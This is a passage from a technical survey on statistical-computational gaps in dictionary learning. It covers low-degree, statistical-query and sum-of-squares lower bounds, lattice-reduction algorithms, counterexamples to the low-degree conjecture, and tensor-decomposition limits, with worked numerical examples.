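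For r matching moments, the lower bound is about d^(r/4) samples. A test that detects a single unusually long sample shows that this bound is tight. Each sample's hidden coefficient takes a value slightly above d^(1/4) with probability about d^(−r/4), and when it does, the sample's squared length increases by more than its usual fluctuation of about √d. With somewhat more than d^(r/4) samples, at least one such sample probably appears, and the test detects it by summing high powers of ‖yᵢ‖² − d.

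The SQ bound overestimates the difficulty of this example because it converts an error of τ into about 1/τ² samples, the number needed to measure an average near 1/2 to within τ. Detecting an event that has probability τ and would otherwise almost never happen takes only about 1/τ samples. With τ = d^(−r/4), the first count is d^(r/2) and the second is d^(r/4).

Atoms active in less than a third of the samples match too few moments for the threshold theorem to imply a gap.

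The table shows the range of N, up to logarithmic factors, in which each framework rules out algorithms. The column for sparse vectors assumes that ρ is well above 1/√d, and c is any small positive constant.

| Framework | Algorithms ruled out | Goal | NGCA | Planted sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials | Polynomials of degree up to a power of log d whose means separate the two cases | Detection | N below d^(q/2) | N below ρ²d² (Mao and Wein) |
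| Statistical queries | Any algorithm with polynomially many VSTAT(N) queries | Detection | N below d^(q/2), if the chi-squared distance is bounded | N below ρ²d² (Ding and Hua) |
| Sum-of-squares | Semidefinite programs of any fixed degree | Certification | N below d^((1−ε)q/2), under two further conditions | N below d^(2(1−ε)) for Bernoulli–Gaussian vectors with fixed ρ; N below d^(3/2−ε) for ±1 vectors (Ghosh and colleagues) |
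| Polynomial threshold tests | Any threshold on a polynomial of degree up to a small power of d | Detection | N below d^((1/4−c)r), if an even number r of moments match | No gap for ρ below 1/3 |

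## Checking whether a lower bound can be trusted

The lower bounds for the planted sparse vector rule out low-degree polynomials, statistical queries and sum-of-squares programs, but a fast algorithm may fall outside these families. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives one for planted vectors whose entries take only a few exact values. It recovers the vector from d + 1 samples in polynomial time.

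For entries of 0 and ±1/√ρ, with d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1, d + 1 is 4,097 samples, while the low-degree and SQ thresholds are about 168,000. For entries of ±1, d + 1 is also far below the SoS bound. No method can improve much on d + 1 in that case, because d − 1 samples do not determine u exactly even if all the signs are known.

### An integer relation among the samples

Suppose that every coefficient vᵢ is +1 or −1. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with

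λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + … = 0.

Gaussian elimination finds them. Since u·yᵢ = vᵢ, taking the inner product of this equation with u gives

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … = 0.

The direction u has dropped out, and the only unknowns left are the signs.

For example, take three samples in the plane: y₁ = (0.2, 1.1), y₂ = (−1.56, −0.08) and y₃ = (1.16, 0.38). They satisfy y₁ = 2.4y₂ + 3.4y₃, so the signs vᵢ = u·yᵢ satisfy v₁ = 2.4v₂ + 3.4v₃. Of the eight possible sign patterns, only (1, −1, 1) and its negative solve this equation. The first pattern gives u·y₁ = 1 and u·y₂ = −1, so u = (0.6, 0.8).

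Trying every sign pattern takes exponential time, so the algorithm searches a lattice instead. Each list of whole numbers x₁, x₂, … gives a lattice vector whose first coordinates are those numbers and whose last coordinate is M(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …), where M is huge. The correct signs make the last coordinate zero, so their vector is unusually short. In the example, where λ = (1, −2.4, −3.4), setting M = 1,000 turns the correct signs into (1, −1, 1, 0), which has length about 1.7, and the wrong guess (2, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 0, −400).

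The LLL algorithm finds short lattice vectors in polynomial time. Its output can be about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest vector, but this is short enough here because Zadik and colleagues choose M = 2^(2d) and prove that, almost certainly, every lattice vector not built from a multiple of the correct answer is longer than 2^(2d). The method also works for larger whole numbers multiplied by a known spacing, which covers the sparse three-valued vector when the spacing is 1/√ρ.

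Zadik and colleagues noted that their algorithm did not contradict the SQ bounds known at the time, because the hard examples behind those bounds had some noise along u. Ding and Hua's later bound covers exact values, so the algorithm does beat that bound.

### How much noise the attack tolerates

The samples may contain plenty of Gaussian noise perpendicular to u, but almost none along u. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, independently found a similar algorithm and worked out how much error it tolerates. With 2d samples, the coefficients may differ from their exact values by about 2^(−Cd), for some constant C. If C = 1 and d = 4,096, this is about 10⁻¹²³³. Storing the samples as double-precision numbers, which are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶, would introduce a larger error than this.

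Noise is damaging because many wrong sign patterns nearly satisfy the relation. For d = 40 there are 41 signs and about 2.2 trillion patterns. If the λᵢ are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the sum λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … has a typical size of 1 for a random pattern, and more than a billion patterns satisfy the relation to within 0.001. Using 2d samples gives d relations instead of one, which excludes far more wrong answers, but LLL may still return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest.

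The attack does not work on continuous coefficients because they do not satisfy a relation in small integers. The nonzero entries of a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector can be any real numbers, so the correct answer does not correspond to a short lattice vector.

The exact zeros also allow another attack on noiseless data. Samples without the atom lie in the hyperplane perpendicular to u, so d of them are linearly dependent and can be used to find u. But a random set of d samples avoids the atom with probability (1 − ρ)^d, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁷ for d = 4,096 and ρ = 0.1. Random sampling finds such a set in polynomial time only if ρ is at most of order (log d)/d, far below the 1/√d at which the conjectured gap begins.

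### The low-degree conjecture

An older example of the same kind uses equations that each state whether the sum of three binary unknowns is odd or even. The task is to distinguish random answers from answers that agree with some hidden assignment of the n unknowns. Gaussian elimination succeeds with somewhat more than n equations, while low-degree polynomials need about n^1.5. For n = 10,000, that is roughly 10,000 equations versus a million. If a small constant fraction of the equations is wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe the problem is hard below n^1.5 equations.

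Samuel Hopkins tried to define the class of problems without such exceptions in his 2018 PhD thesis. For graphs with n vertices, his low-degree conjecture has three conditions:

- Under the noise distribution, each pair of vertices is joined independently with probability 1/2.
- Relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
- The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0.

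If each entry of the planted graph is independently replaced, with some fixed probability, by a fresh coin flip, then according to the conjecture no polynomial-time test can distinguish the result from pure noise with an error probability that tends to zero. This holds however small the fixed probability is. The symmetry condition is meant to exclude problems where information is hidden in special positions, and the added noise to keep Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction from working.

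For Gaussian samples, the natural noise replaces y with √(1 − δ²)·y + δz, where z is a fresh Gaussian vector. This adds noise along u, so Zadik and colleagues do not regard their algorithm as a counterexample. They also note that planted clique fails the noise condition, because resampling a few per cent of the edges destroys the clique. The conjecture would support only the hardness of finding an unusually dense group of vertices.

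It is unclear whether low-degree lower bounds can be trusted when the noise rate shrinks as the problem grows. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) studies parity equations that each involve five of n unknowns, where a fraction n^(−0.7) of the equations are wrong. With about n^1.8 equations, its algorithm runs in roughly e^(n^0.1) time, faster than low-degree bounds suggest is possible. The paper doesn't count this as a standard counterexample, since the low-degree conjecture assumes a constant noise rate.

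### Counterexamples from error-correcting codes

Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, used an error-correcting code to refute the version of the conjecture for real-valued data. A random straight line illustrates the idea. Its values at any two points are unrelated, but together they determine its value at every other point. For a random polynomial of higher degree, with arithmetic in a finite number system, any small set of values is exactly uniform. A low-degree test therefore cannot detect the code, but a decoder that uses all the values can, even when some contain errors.

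In Holmgren and Wein's example, the digits of each real number store both a code symbol and its position, so the code can still be decoded after the data is shuffled. Hopkins's noise replaced some entries and left the others exact, which a decoder can tolerate. Holmgren and Wein proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every entry instead. They also gave a binary example in which the order of the entries matters, which shows that the conjecture needs its symmetry condition.

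Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted a broader version of the low-degree conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. In that version, a bounded advantage up to degree D rules out algorithms with running time n^D, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. Their random graphs satisfy all of Hopkins's conditions and have zero advantage up to degree almost n, yet a test succeeds in time n^O(log n). The test spends most of that time searching for a few rows that it needs to decode the rest. They also found a polynomial-time test for rectangular tables whose rows and columns are shuffled separately. This case is more relevant to dictionary learning, since N samples in d dimensions form a rectangular table.

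In July 2026, Songtao Mao (not the co-author of Mao and Wein) refuted Hopkins's original polynomial-time version of the low-degree conjecture in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. In the counterexample, each vertex gets a fixed string of bits, and a random formula in arithmetic modulo 2 turns each pair of strings into an edge or a non-edge. The strings are chosen so that any small set of edges is exactly uniform. The advantage is therefore zero up to a degree of order (log n)², or any higher fixed power of log n.

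The test works as follows:

1. Choose a number of anchor vertices proportional to log n, and about √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, list the bits that record its edges to the anchors.
3. Extend each list with products of several of its bits, up to a fixed limit on the number of factors.
4. Make the lists the columns of a matrix and compute its rank modulo 2.

The columns are almost always linearly independent in a random graph, but in the planted graph they all come from polynomials of fairly low degree in a few hidden bits, so they lie in a smaller space and are linearly dependent. Noise does not hide this if it leaves many columns untouched. With 50 anchors and 1% of the edges resampled, about 60% of the columns have no resampled edge. The test takes on the order of n² steps, about as long as reading the graph.

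Mao extends the construction to Gaussian data with noise in every entry, so Gaussian noise and symmetry do not guarantee that a low-degree prediction is correct. Still, none of these codes resembles a random dictionary. Their data satisfy equations designed in finite arithmetic. Low-degree polynomials have no advantage at all on such data, but they can detect a sparse atom given enough samples.

Buhai and colleagues also give an example that does not use codes, in which the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix distinguishes two distributions that low-degree polynomials cannot. The example requires noise with dependent entries, whereas the noise in the planted sparse vector problem has independent Gaussian entries.

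### A hidden subspace that low-degree tests miss

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a counterexample much closer to the hidden-direction problem. In robust subspace recovery, a fraction α of the samples lies in an unknown subspace and the rest are spread out. Under the paper's noise distribution, each sample is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by a standard Gaussian scalar. In the simplest planted distribution, each sample is instead zero with probability α.

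For d = 4,096, one can take α = 1/64 and N = 532. About eight of the planted samples are then zero, while pure noise almost surely contains none, so looking for samples at or near zero solves the problem. Yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order √d/log d.

To see why, let f be a polynomial of one sample with f(0) = 0. Moving a fraction α of the samples to zero changes the mean of f by only α times its original value. Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that, for a polynomial of degree D, the original mean is at most about √D standard deviations, because the lengths of the samples vary so widely. The squared advantage from N samples is then only Nα²D, up to constants. In this example, Nα² is 0.13.

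This argument fails if the noise is a standard Gaussian vector. For d = 4,096, its squared length varies so little that a zero sample is about 45 standard deviations from the mean, and a low-degree polynomial easily detects it. The counterexample therefore does not undermine the low-degree bound for the planted sparse vector. The hidden subspaces also differ in dimension, since the samples without the atom fill a hyperplane of dimension d − 1 in the planted vector problem, whereas Jia and Vijayaraghavan use a subspace of dimension zero or one.

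A single statistical query also solves the version with zero samples, by estimating how often a sample is close to zero. The true frequency is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the VSTAT oracle's error is at most 0.005. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that SQ algorithms fail when the special samples lie on an unknown line. A polynomial-time algorithm solves that version by looking for two nearly parallel samples, even if each sample is perturbed by up to a constant fraction of its length.

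With a full dictionary, any sample with a single active atom is a multiple of that atom, so it lies on an unknown line. How often this happens depends strongly on k. With m = 1,000 atoms that are independently active in 1% of samples, the average k is 10, and a given atom is active alone in about one sample in 2.3 million. Getting two such samples takes about 4.6 million samples on average. If the atoms are active in 5% of samples, the average k is 50, and getting two takes about 7 × 10²³. A low-degree bound for very sparse dictionaries should therefore be checked against a search for parallel samples, but this search soon requires too many samples as k grows.

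### Support from lattice problems

A reduction is stronger evidence because it covers every polynomial-time algorithm. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved one for continuous learning with errors, where the data have a hidden periodic structure along one direction, u. In the version relevant here, each sample's coefficient along u is a whole-number multiple of 1/γ, drawn from a roughly Gaussian distribution, plus a small amount of Gaussian noise. The samples therefore form thin parallel layers perpendicular to u, often called "Gaussian pancakes".

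Zadik and colleagues explain that even detecting these layers is hard if γ is at least 2√d and the noise is at least some fixed power of 1/d. For d = 4,096, this condition on γ means the layers are at most 1/128 apart. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. Without the noise, LLL finds u from d + 1 samples, so a small amount of noise changes this NGCA problem from easy to hard.

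The theorem does not cover sparse coefficients. In the case it covers, the layers are so close together that the low moments of the coefficients are almost exactly Gaussian, and no polynomial number of samples makes the problem easy. With sparse coefficients, the spectral method succeeds once there are enough samples. A reduction for sparse coefficients would therefore have to show that the problem is hard below ρ²d² samples without also implying that it is hard above that number.

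### The case for and against the framework

Wein defends low-degree bounds mainly by listing dozens of problems in which they match the best known algorithms, including planted clique, community detection and the planted vector in a random subspace. He also argues that a low-degree threshold can be meaningful even when a faster algorithm exists. In the parity example, any fast method that tolerates a constant fraction of errors appears to need n^1.5 equations, and this threshold may matter more in practice than the one for perfect data.

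He is more cautious about predictions of superpolynomial running times. In many such cases, nobody has shown that polynomials of the predicted degree succeed, so a lower bound on the degree is weaker evidence of the true running time.

Researchers still use the conjecture. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026), for instance, bases its hardness claim on a generalised form that limits how many data entries each term may involve but not their exponents. The critics do not propose abandoning low-degree bounds. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as possible evidence of hardness but want it used more carefully, and Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture needs a further condition. Jia and Vijayaraghavan's objection is harder to dismiss because their algorithm is simple, tolerates noise and does not rely on algebra. It exploits an excess of samples in a very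 small region, which low-degree moments can fail to detect.

The record is good evidence for problems that resemble those on Wein's list, such as the noisy planted sparse vector problem. It is weaker evidence for problems where the data has an unusual noise distribution or many nearly identical samples.

### How to test a claimed bound

1. **Add noise to every entry and recompute the threshold.** For a Bernoulli–Gaussian vector and δ = 0.1, the excess fourth moment falls by 2%, so the spectral method needs about 4% more samples. The low-degree threshold rises by the same proportion. If a proof depends on exact values such as ±1, the bound is credible only for a noisy version of the problem.
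2. **Look for structure that an algorithm could exploit directly.** Check whether the coefficients are multiples of a common number, whether the data satisfy equations in finite arithmetic, and whether several samples lie close to the same line or low-dimensional subspace.
3. **Compare the distributions with the conditions of the conjecture.** The entries should be independent under the noise distribution, and relabelling should leave the planted distribution unchanged. For a table of samples, rows and columns need separate relabelling, and Buhai and colleagues' rectangular example shows that even this symmetry is not sufficient.
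4. **Look for a reduction that covers the same distribution and number of samples.** The theorem for Gaussian pancakes, for example, does not show that sparse coefficients are hard to recover. A reduction from planted clique also depends on the hardness of planted clique, which itself fails the conjecture's noise condition.

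## Recovering all atoms from moments and the limit on their number

The spectral method for the planted sparse vector fails on a full dictionary because it compresses the fourth moments into a d × d matrix. Moment methods for whole dictionaries instead keep all the moments in a tensor. An order-p tensor is an array of dᵖ numbers, each with p indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2.

### The cumulant identity

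These methods use cumulants, which are adjusted moments. For a random number with mean 0, the second cumulant is the variance, the third is the third moment, and the fourth is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) explains that cumulants are useful because a Gaussian's cumulants above order two are zero, and because each cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their cumulants.

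Take any direction v. The inner product of v with a sample is the sum of (v·aⱼ)xⱼ over all atoms, plus Gaussian noise. Multiplying a random number by c multiplies its order-p cumulant by cᵖ. If the coefficients are independent and p is at least 3, then

κₚ(v·y) = Σⱼ κₚ(xⱼ)(v·aⱼ)ᵖ.

Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, derive the fourth-order case from the characteristic function, the average of exp(i v·y). Independence makes this function a product with one factor per atom, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating four times gives the fourth cumulants. Since the equation holds for every v, it fixes the whole cumulant tensor:

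Kₚ = Σⱼ κₚ(xⱼ) aⱼ^⊗p.

Here a^⊗p is the tensor whose entries are all the products of p entries of a. Auddy and Yuan assume m = d, but the derivation works for any m. Recovering the dictionary now means splitting a tensor into m such terms, which is called tensor decomposition.

The identity requires coefficients with a nonzero cumulant of order p. Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with variance 1 have κ₄ = 3/ρ − 3 but κ₃ = 0. Nonnegative coefficients usually have a nonzero κ₃. For example, a coefficient that is a fixed positive number in 10% of samples and zero otherwise has a κ₃ of about 2.7 after rescaling to variance 1. Dependence between coefficients adds terms that combine different atoms.

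### Why a matrix is not enough

At p = 2, the tensor is the covariance matrix, which is the same for A and a rotated version AR. For example, if the coefficients have variance 1, a dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and one with unit atoms along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the identity as their covariance matrix. Their fourth-order tensors differ, because the fourth powers of the atoms' inner products with v = (1, 0) add up to 1 for the first dictionary and 1/2 for the second.

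A higher-order tensor may still not be enough to recover an overcomplete dictionary. For the three atoms at 120° in the plane, the fourth powers of a unit vector's inner products with the atoms add up to 9/8 in every direction, so if all three coefficients have the same κ₄, the fourth-order tensor contains no information about where the atoms point. The third powers add up to 0.75 cos 3θ, where θ is the angle from the first atom, and this sum is largest exactly at the three atoms. The coefficients in that example are nonnegative, so the third-order tensor is available.

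### Simultaneous diagonalisation

If the atoms are linearly independent, ordinary linear algebra can decompose a third-order tensor. Multiplying the tensor by a vector g along one index gives a d × d matrix,

T_g = Σⱼ κ₃(xⱼ)(g·aⱼ) aⱼaⱼᵀ.

Replacing g with another vector h changes only the weights in the sum. When m = d and T_h is invertible, the atoms are the eigenvectors of T_g T_h⁻¹, with eigenvalues (g·aⱼ)/(h·aⱼ).

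For example, let the atoms be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with κ₃ = 1. With h = (1, 0), the rows of T_h are (1.216, 0.288) and (0.288, 0.384). With g = (0, 1), the rows of T_g are (0.288, 0.384) and (0.384, 0.512). An algorithm can compute both matrices without knowing the atoms. The product T_g T_h⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 4/3). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 4/3, and its eigenvectors point along (1, 0) and (3, 4), the directions of the two atoms.

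The same idea works at order four with a d × d matrix G in place of g. Atom j then has weight κ₄(xⱼ) times aⱼᵀGaⱼ. The earlier spectral method in effect sets G to the identity, so atoms with equal κ₄ get equal weights, but a random G gives them different weights. If the atoms are perpendicular, they are then the eigenvectors of the single matrix built with these weights.

Simultaneous diagonalisation no longer works when there are more atoms than dimensions, because a d × d matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only d eigenvector directions, so the atoms cannot all be eigenvectors.

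### How many atoms a tensor can hold

Larger dictionaries are recoverable in principle. An order-p tensor has about dᵖ entries, each giving one equation, and each atom has d unknowns, so the equations can determine on the order of d^(p−1) atoms. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) cites a theorem that the decomposition is unique for random atoms up to a number of that order. Polynomial-time algorithms are expected to recover only up to about d^(p/2) atoms.

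The table gives these limits for d = 4,096, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The storage figures include each set of equal entries once, at four bytes per number.

| | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms with a unique decomposition, d^(p−1) | 16.8 million | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Atoms within reach of efficient algorithms, d^(p/2) | 262,000 | 16.8 million |
| Entries in the tensor | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
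| Storage | 46 GB | 47 TB |

Known algorithms reach the efficient limit for p = 3 and p = 4. For p ≥ 5, the best guarantees that Wein found in the literature reach only d^⌊(p − 1)/2⌋ atoms. At p = 5 that is 16.8 million atoms, the same as at p = 4, while the efficient limit of d^(5/2) is about 1.1 billion.

For even p, the d^(p/2) limit comes from rearranging the tensor into a matrix with d^(p/2) rows and columns. Each atom adds a rank-1 term, and the total rank cannot exceed the size of the matrix. At p = 4, the matrix has many repeated rows because the tensor is symmetric, so its rank is at most d(d + 1)/2, or 8.4 million, which is about half of d^2.

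An algorithm can contract the fourth-moment tensor with a matrix G without storing the tensor, by averaging (yᵀGy)yyᵀ over the samples. This average is only a d × d matrix.

### Wein's theorem

Wein proved a low-degree lower bound at d^(p/2) for a slightly modified problem. Each atom is a random vector of d signs, with length √d instead of 1, and the algorithm receives the tensor

T = (1 + δ)a₁^⊗p + a₂^⊗p + … + aₘ^⊗p.

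The factor 1 + δ makes one atom's term slightly larger, which gives the algorithm a definite target. Without it, nothing would distinguish a₁ from the other atoms. The order p is odd, because for even p, a₁ and −a₁ give the same tensor. (A version of the theorem also covers even p.)

The task is to estimate the first entry of a₁, which is +1 or −1. The low-degree mean squared error is the smallest average of (f(T) − a₁₁)² that any polynomial f of degree at most D can achieve. A perfect estimate has error 0, while always answering 0 has error 1. Suppose m grows like a fixed power of d. Wein proves that:

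- If m grows more slowly than d^(p/2), some polynomial of degree proportional to log d has an error that tends to 0.
- If m grows faster than d^(p/2), every polynomial up to some small power of d in degree has an error that tends to 1.

The successful polynomial multiplies together about log d copies of the tensor. Evaluating it directly takes quasi-polynomial time, but Wein expects that adapting existing algorithms would give a polynomial-time method for p = 3 and 4.

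To prove the lower bound, Wein rewrites each polynomial f in the tensor's entries as a polynomial in the hidden signs. Because the signs are independent, different products of them are uncorrelated, so the mean square of f is the sum of the squared coefficients of the rewritten polynomial. The change of variables is linear, and an explicit formula for its inverse limits how strongly f can correlate with a₁₁.

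An algorithm that recovers all atoms and their weights, for any weights between 1 and 1 + δ, also finds the largest term. The evidence of hardness therefore extends to full decomposition with unequal weights, but not formally to equal weights. In dictionary learning, the weights are the cumulants κₚ(xⱼ), which differ when some atoms are active more often than others.

As with the earlier low-degree theorems, the constants are too large for realistic dimensions. For p = 3, the proof requires m to be at least 513 · D⁷ · d^1.5. At d = 4,096, this is about 134 million atoms even for D = 1, more than a third-order tensor of this size can determine.

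The bound also applies only to algorithms that start from tensors of order up to p. An algorithm that has the samples can use a higher-order tensor or information that the tensor discards. For a dictionary with a few times more atoms than dimensions, m is well below d^1.5 once d is in the thousands, so the limit on the number of atoms is unlikely to be the main obstacle if the atoms are close to random.

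### Why a test against noise does not explain the hardness

Most of the low-degree bounds in earlier sections show that recovery is hard by showing that even detection is hard. This approach fails for tensor decomposition because a degree-four polynomial in the entries distinguishes T from a Gaussian tensor whose entries have the same means and covariances whenever m is well below dᵖ. For d = 4,096 and p = 3, detection is therefore easy up to about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ atoms, while recovery appears to become hard at about 262,000.

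Earlier low-degree methods for estimation could handle such a difference, but only when the input was a signal plus noise with independent entries. Here the other m − 1 atoms act as the noise, and the entries of their tensor are not independent. Statistical query bounds do not apply either, because the input is one tensor instead of many samples. A sum-of-squares bound would concern certification rather than estimation.

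Wein interprets the theorem as evidence of hardness only when the tensor contains some noise. Without noise, the extra weight δ reveals the signs of a₁. For example, if p = 3 and δ = 0.1, the entry of T with all three indices equal to i is 1.1 times the i-th sign of a₁, plus a whole number. The sign is therefore positive if the entry is 17.1 and negative if it is 16.9. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well above 1 in each entry hides this difference. Wein believes the low-degree estimator tolerates noise up to nearly d^(p/4), which is 512 for p = 3 and d = 4,096.

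### Random and generic atoms

In high dimensions, random atoms are nearly perpendicular, and algorithms that recover up to d^1.5 atoms from third-order moments depend on this. They search for directions v in which the sum of (v·aⱼ)³ is large, which lie close to the atoms when the atoms are random. When atoms are correlated, the sum can be larger between them than at any one of them. For two atoms 20° apart, it is 1.83 at either atom but 1.91 halfway between them.

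Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, study generic components, which may be any vectors outside a set of measure zero. Their algorithm rearranges the tensor into a larger matrix, called a flattening. If each component adds a term of rank R to this matrix and the ranks add up, the total rank reveals m. This can work only while mR does not exceed the size of the matrix. Different flattenings allow different numbers of components:

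- A single d × d slice of the tensor has R = 1, so it allows up to d components.
- An older construction by Strassen uses a 3d × 3d matrix with R = 2, which allows 1.5d.
- Koszul–Young flattenings come in increasing sizes. A matrix with 10d rows has R = 6 and allows 1.67d, and one with 35d rows has R = 20 and allows 1.75d. The limit approaches 2d as the matrix grows.

Kothari and colleagues prove that the ranks add up for generic components and show how to extract the components from the columns of the matrix. For any fixed ε > 0, their algorithm handles up to (2 − ε)d components in polynomial time once d is large enough.

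The improvement is asymptotic. At d = 4,096, the theorem guarantees at most about 4,900 components, and the matrix for that many components has 199 million rows. Koiran's earlier algorithm already handled 4d/3 components, or about 5,460.

Kothari and colleagues also show that no Koszul–Young flattening can have ranks that add up beyond 2d components, and no linear flattening can beyond 6d + 2. A similar limit of 64D²d holds for flattenings whose entries are polynomials of degree D in the tensor's entries. These results don't rule out other kinds of algorithms, but they suggest that generic components may be fundamentally harder to recover than random ones at order three. At d = 4,096, the 2d limit is 8,192 components, compared with 262,000 for random atoms.

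The difference disappears at order four, where known algorithms decompose generic tensors with up to a constant times d² components. For correlated atoms, a fourth-order tensor may therefore be worth the extra resources it requires, even when the coefficients are skewed enough to use a third-order one.

The Koszul–Young algorithm does not yet apply to dictionary learning. Its guarantee assumes an exactly known tensor in which each term is a product of three unrelated vectors. A cumulant tensor estimated from samples is noisy, and each of its terms repeats the same atom three times. Kothari and colleagues leave both cases open.

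### How many samples the tensor needs

An algorithm has to estimate the cumulant tensor from data. Tang and colleagues measure the error in spectral norm, which is the largest absolute value the error takes when multiplied by p unit vectors. If the data are whitened (transformed so that their covariance is the identity) and don't have heavy tails, the tensor computed directly from sample averages has an error of about d^(p/2)/N. Once N reaches d^(p−1), the error becomes √(d/N), which is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 at d = 4,096 takes about 2.6 million samples for p = 3 and 168 million for p = 4.

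Recovering an overcomplete dictionary takes more samples. If m = 10d and the atoms are well spread out, whitening shrinks each atom's length by a factor of √10 and its fourth-order term by a factor of 100. Keeping the error equally small relative to each term would take about 100 times as many samples, or 17 billion in this example. Sparser coefficients help because their κ₄ is larger, but their heavier tails make the estimated tensor less accurate.

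A longer running time can partly make up for fewer samples. In tensor principal component analysis (tensor PCA), the input is the tensor of a single hidden vector plus independent Gaussian noise. *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA* (Fu and Sohn, 2026) proves that polynomials of degree D fail if the signal is below a constant times d^(−p/4) · D^(−(p−2)/4). At p = 4, quadrupling the degree halves this bound. If the sampling error behaves like independent noise of size 1/√N, halving the bound corresponds to using a quarter of the samples. But under the usual heuristic, the running time is exponential in D, so large reductions in samples soon require too much time.

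Testing whether the cumulant tensor is zero can be harder than estimating it. Tang and colleagues find that for N between d^(p/2) and d^(p−1), a simple estimator has error d^(p/2)/N, while, under a low-degree conjecture, efficient tests miss some tensors of norm up to about √(d^(p/2)/N). At d = 4,096 and p = 4, with 1.7 billion samples, the estimator's error is 0.01 and the tests miss some tensors of norm up to about 0.1, ignoring logarithms. The usual argument that recovery implies detection fails here because it requires computing the estimate's spectral norm, which is NP-hard in general. This result concerns arbitrary tensors. For a tensor built from atoms, knowing the atoms usually makes the check easy.

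### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the model y = Ax with m = d and independent coefficients that need not be sparse. After whitening, the atoms are perpendicular, so their number poses no problem and the only question is how many samples are necessary. Auddy and Yuan assume that every coefficient has a fourth cumulant bounded away from zero. They prove that, with unlimited computing time, on the order of d/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient to estimate all atoms to within error ε.

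FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, searches for directions v in which the average of (v·y)⁴ is far from its Gaussian value. Auddy and Yuan prove that with far fewer than d² samples, even the direction with the largest sample average is nearly perpendicular to every atom. A single sample can cause this. For d = 4,096, a sample y has length about 64, so if v points along it, (v·y)⁴ is about 16.8 million. With N = 100,000 samples, this one adds about 168 to the average, whereas the average along an atom with ρ = 0.1 is about 30.

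The estimator that needs only about d samples limits the influence of such extreme values, but it first estimates the fourth moment in as many as 9ᵈ directions, or about 10³⁹⁰⁹ for d = 4,096. Auddy and Yuan also give an efficient algorithm that needs about d² samples. It multiplies an improved estimate of the tensor by at least d² random matrices G and keeps the one that makes an atom stand out most clearly. At d = 4,096, the selected G gives one atom a random weight of about 5.8 and the others at most about 4.1. A refinement similar to FastICA then improves the estimate.

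Auddy and Yuan also state that polynomials of degree up to order log d cannot estimate all atoms accurately when N is below a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰. Combined with the other results, this would establish a gap between d and d² samples for recovering whole square dictionaries. However, the outlined proof does not seem to work. It assumes that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish two fixed matrices, P and Q, where some column of P is at least 45° from every column of Q. But a test designed for P can project the samples onto that column and average the fourth powers. If every coefficient has κ₄ = 27, the average is 30 under P and at most 16.5 under Q. For Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with ρ = 0.1, several thousand samples are enough to tell these values apart, however large d is.

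The theorem may still be true, but it would need a different proof. Tang and colleagues treat the gap as established, citing Auddy and Yuan and one other work. Their own conditional bound for detection also gives d² at p = 4, but it uses a construction close to the problem of one hidden non-Gaussian direction, so it does not settle the case where all d coefficients are non-Gaussian.

### Gaps for dictionaries with one active atom

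Recent work on clustering gives low-degree gaps for recovering whole dictionaries in a special case, the Gaussian mixture. Each sample is one of m unknown centres plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. The centres are atoms of length Δ, and each sample contains exactly one of them. If Δ² is well above log m, someone who knows the centres can tell which one produced each sample, so learning the dictionary is hard whenever grouping the samples by centre is hard.

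*Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) proves that, for m up to about d, low-degree polynomials can do no better than guessing when Δ² is below both √d and √(dm²/N), up to logarithmic factors. The proof simplifies earlier ones by first treating the assignment of samples to centres as known and then averaging over it.

Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, study random centres with m > d. Let q be the smallest whole number for which d^(q/2) is at least m. Their threshold for Δ² is

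√d · min(1, (m²/N)^(1/q)),

up to factors smaller than any power of d. Low-degree polynomials fail below it. They succeed above it as long as 2 log m/log d is not a whole number and Δ² is not too small. The condition on q matches Wein's limit, because a tensor of order q is the first with room for m random atoms. At lower orders, the random positions of the centres cause fluctuations larger than the signal, and extra samples do not reduce them.

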